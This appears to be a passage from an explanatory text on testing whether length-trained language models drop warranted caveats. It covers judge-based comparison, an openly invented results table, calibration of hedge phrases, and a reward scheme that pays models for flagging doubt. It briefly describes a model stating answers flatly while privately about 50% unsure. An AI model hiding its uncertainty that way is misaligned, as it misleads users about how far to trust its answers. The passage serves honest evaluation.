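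A judge then reads the control's and the length-trained model's answers to each question side by side, in random order and without their reasoning traces. For each answer, it marks whether there is a caveat and, if so, whether the caveat identifies the real problem and is warranted. Asking the judge which answer seems more careful would favor the one with more warnings. A person should check a sample of the judge's marks, including answers it marked as having no caveat.

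The following invented results show two length-trained models that give the same number of caveats:

| | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted caveats given, of 200 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| Needless caveats given, of 200 | 80 | 14 | 60 |
| Total caveats | 180 | 110 | 110 |

Model A dropped mostly needless warnings, so its remaining ones are more useful than the control's. Model B dropped half of the warnings its users needed. Two hundred questions per group are enough to detect a loss that large, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about twice as many.

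The strength of a caveat matters too, since "I'm almost certain" and "this is a guess" should not count the same. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human readers' ratings to turn such phrases into numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. Its training examples came from short factual questions, so it would need checking on longer answers.

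The evaluator can check whether a model is still uncertain when it omits a caveat by asking it afterwards how likely its answer is to be right. If it gives 50% to an answer it stated flatly, the model was still uncertain but left that out of the answer. The evaluator can also repeat the test with an instruction to hedge when unsure. In Tao and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, this instruction raised the AUROC of GPT-5 mini's hedges from 0.76 to 0.81. If the instruction closes the gap between the length-trained model and the control, the developer can restore the caveats with a prompt.

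If prompting isn't enough, the developer may have to reward expressed doubt directly, since a grader that reads only the answer gives nothing for it. Guo and colleagues did this by training a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, using the marker pays when

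$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below about 57%. On one test set, confident factual errors without a marker fell from 48.5% of wrong answers to 4.3%. Across six datasets the gain was smaller, with the share of wrong answers that carried a marker rising from 38.0% to 58.7%.

Accuracy on those datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but so did the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required format, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses in that format, accuracy was probably about the same before and after training. Training therefore seems to have made doubt more visible without making the model much better at answering.
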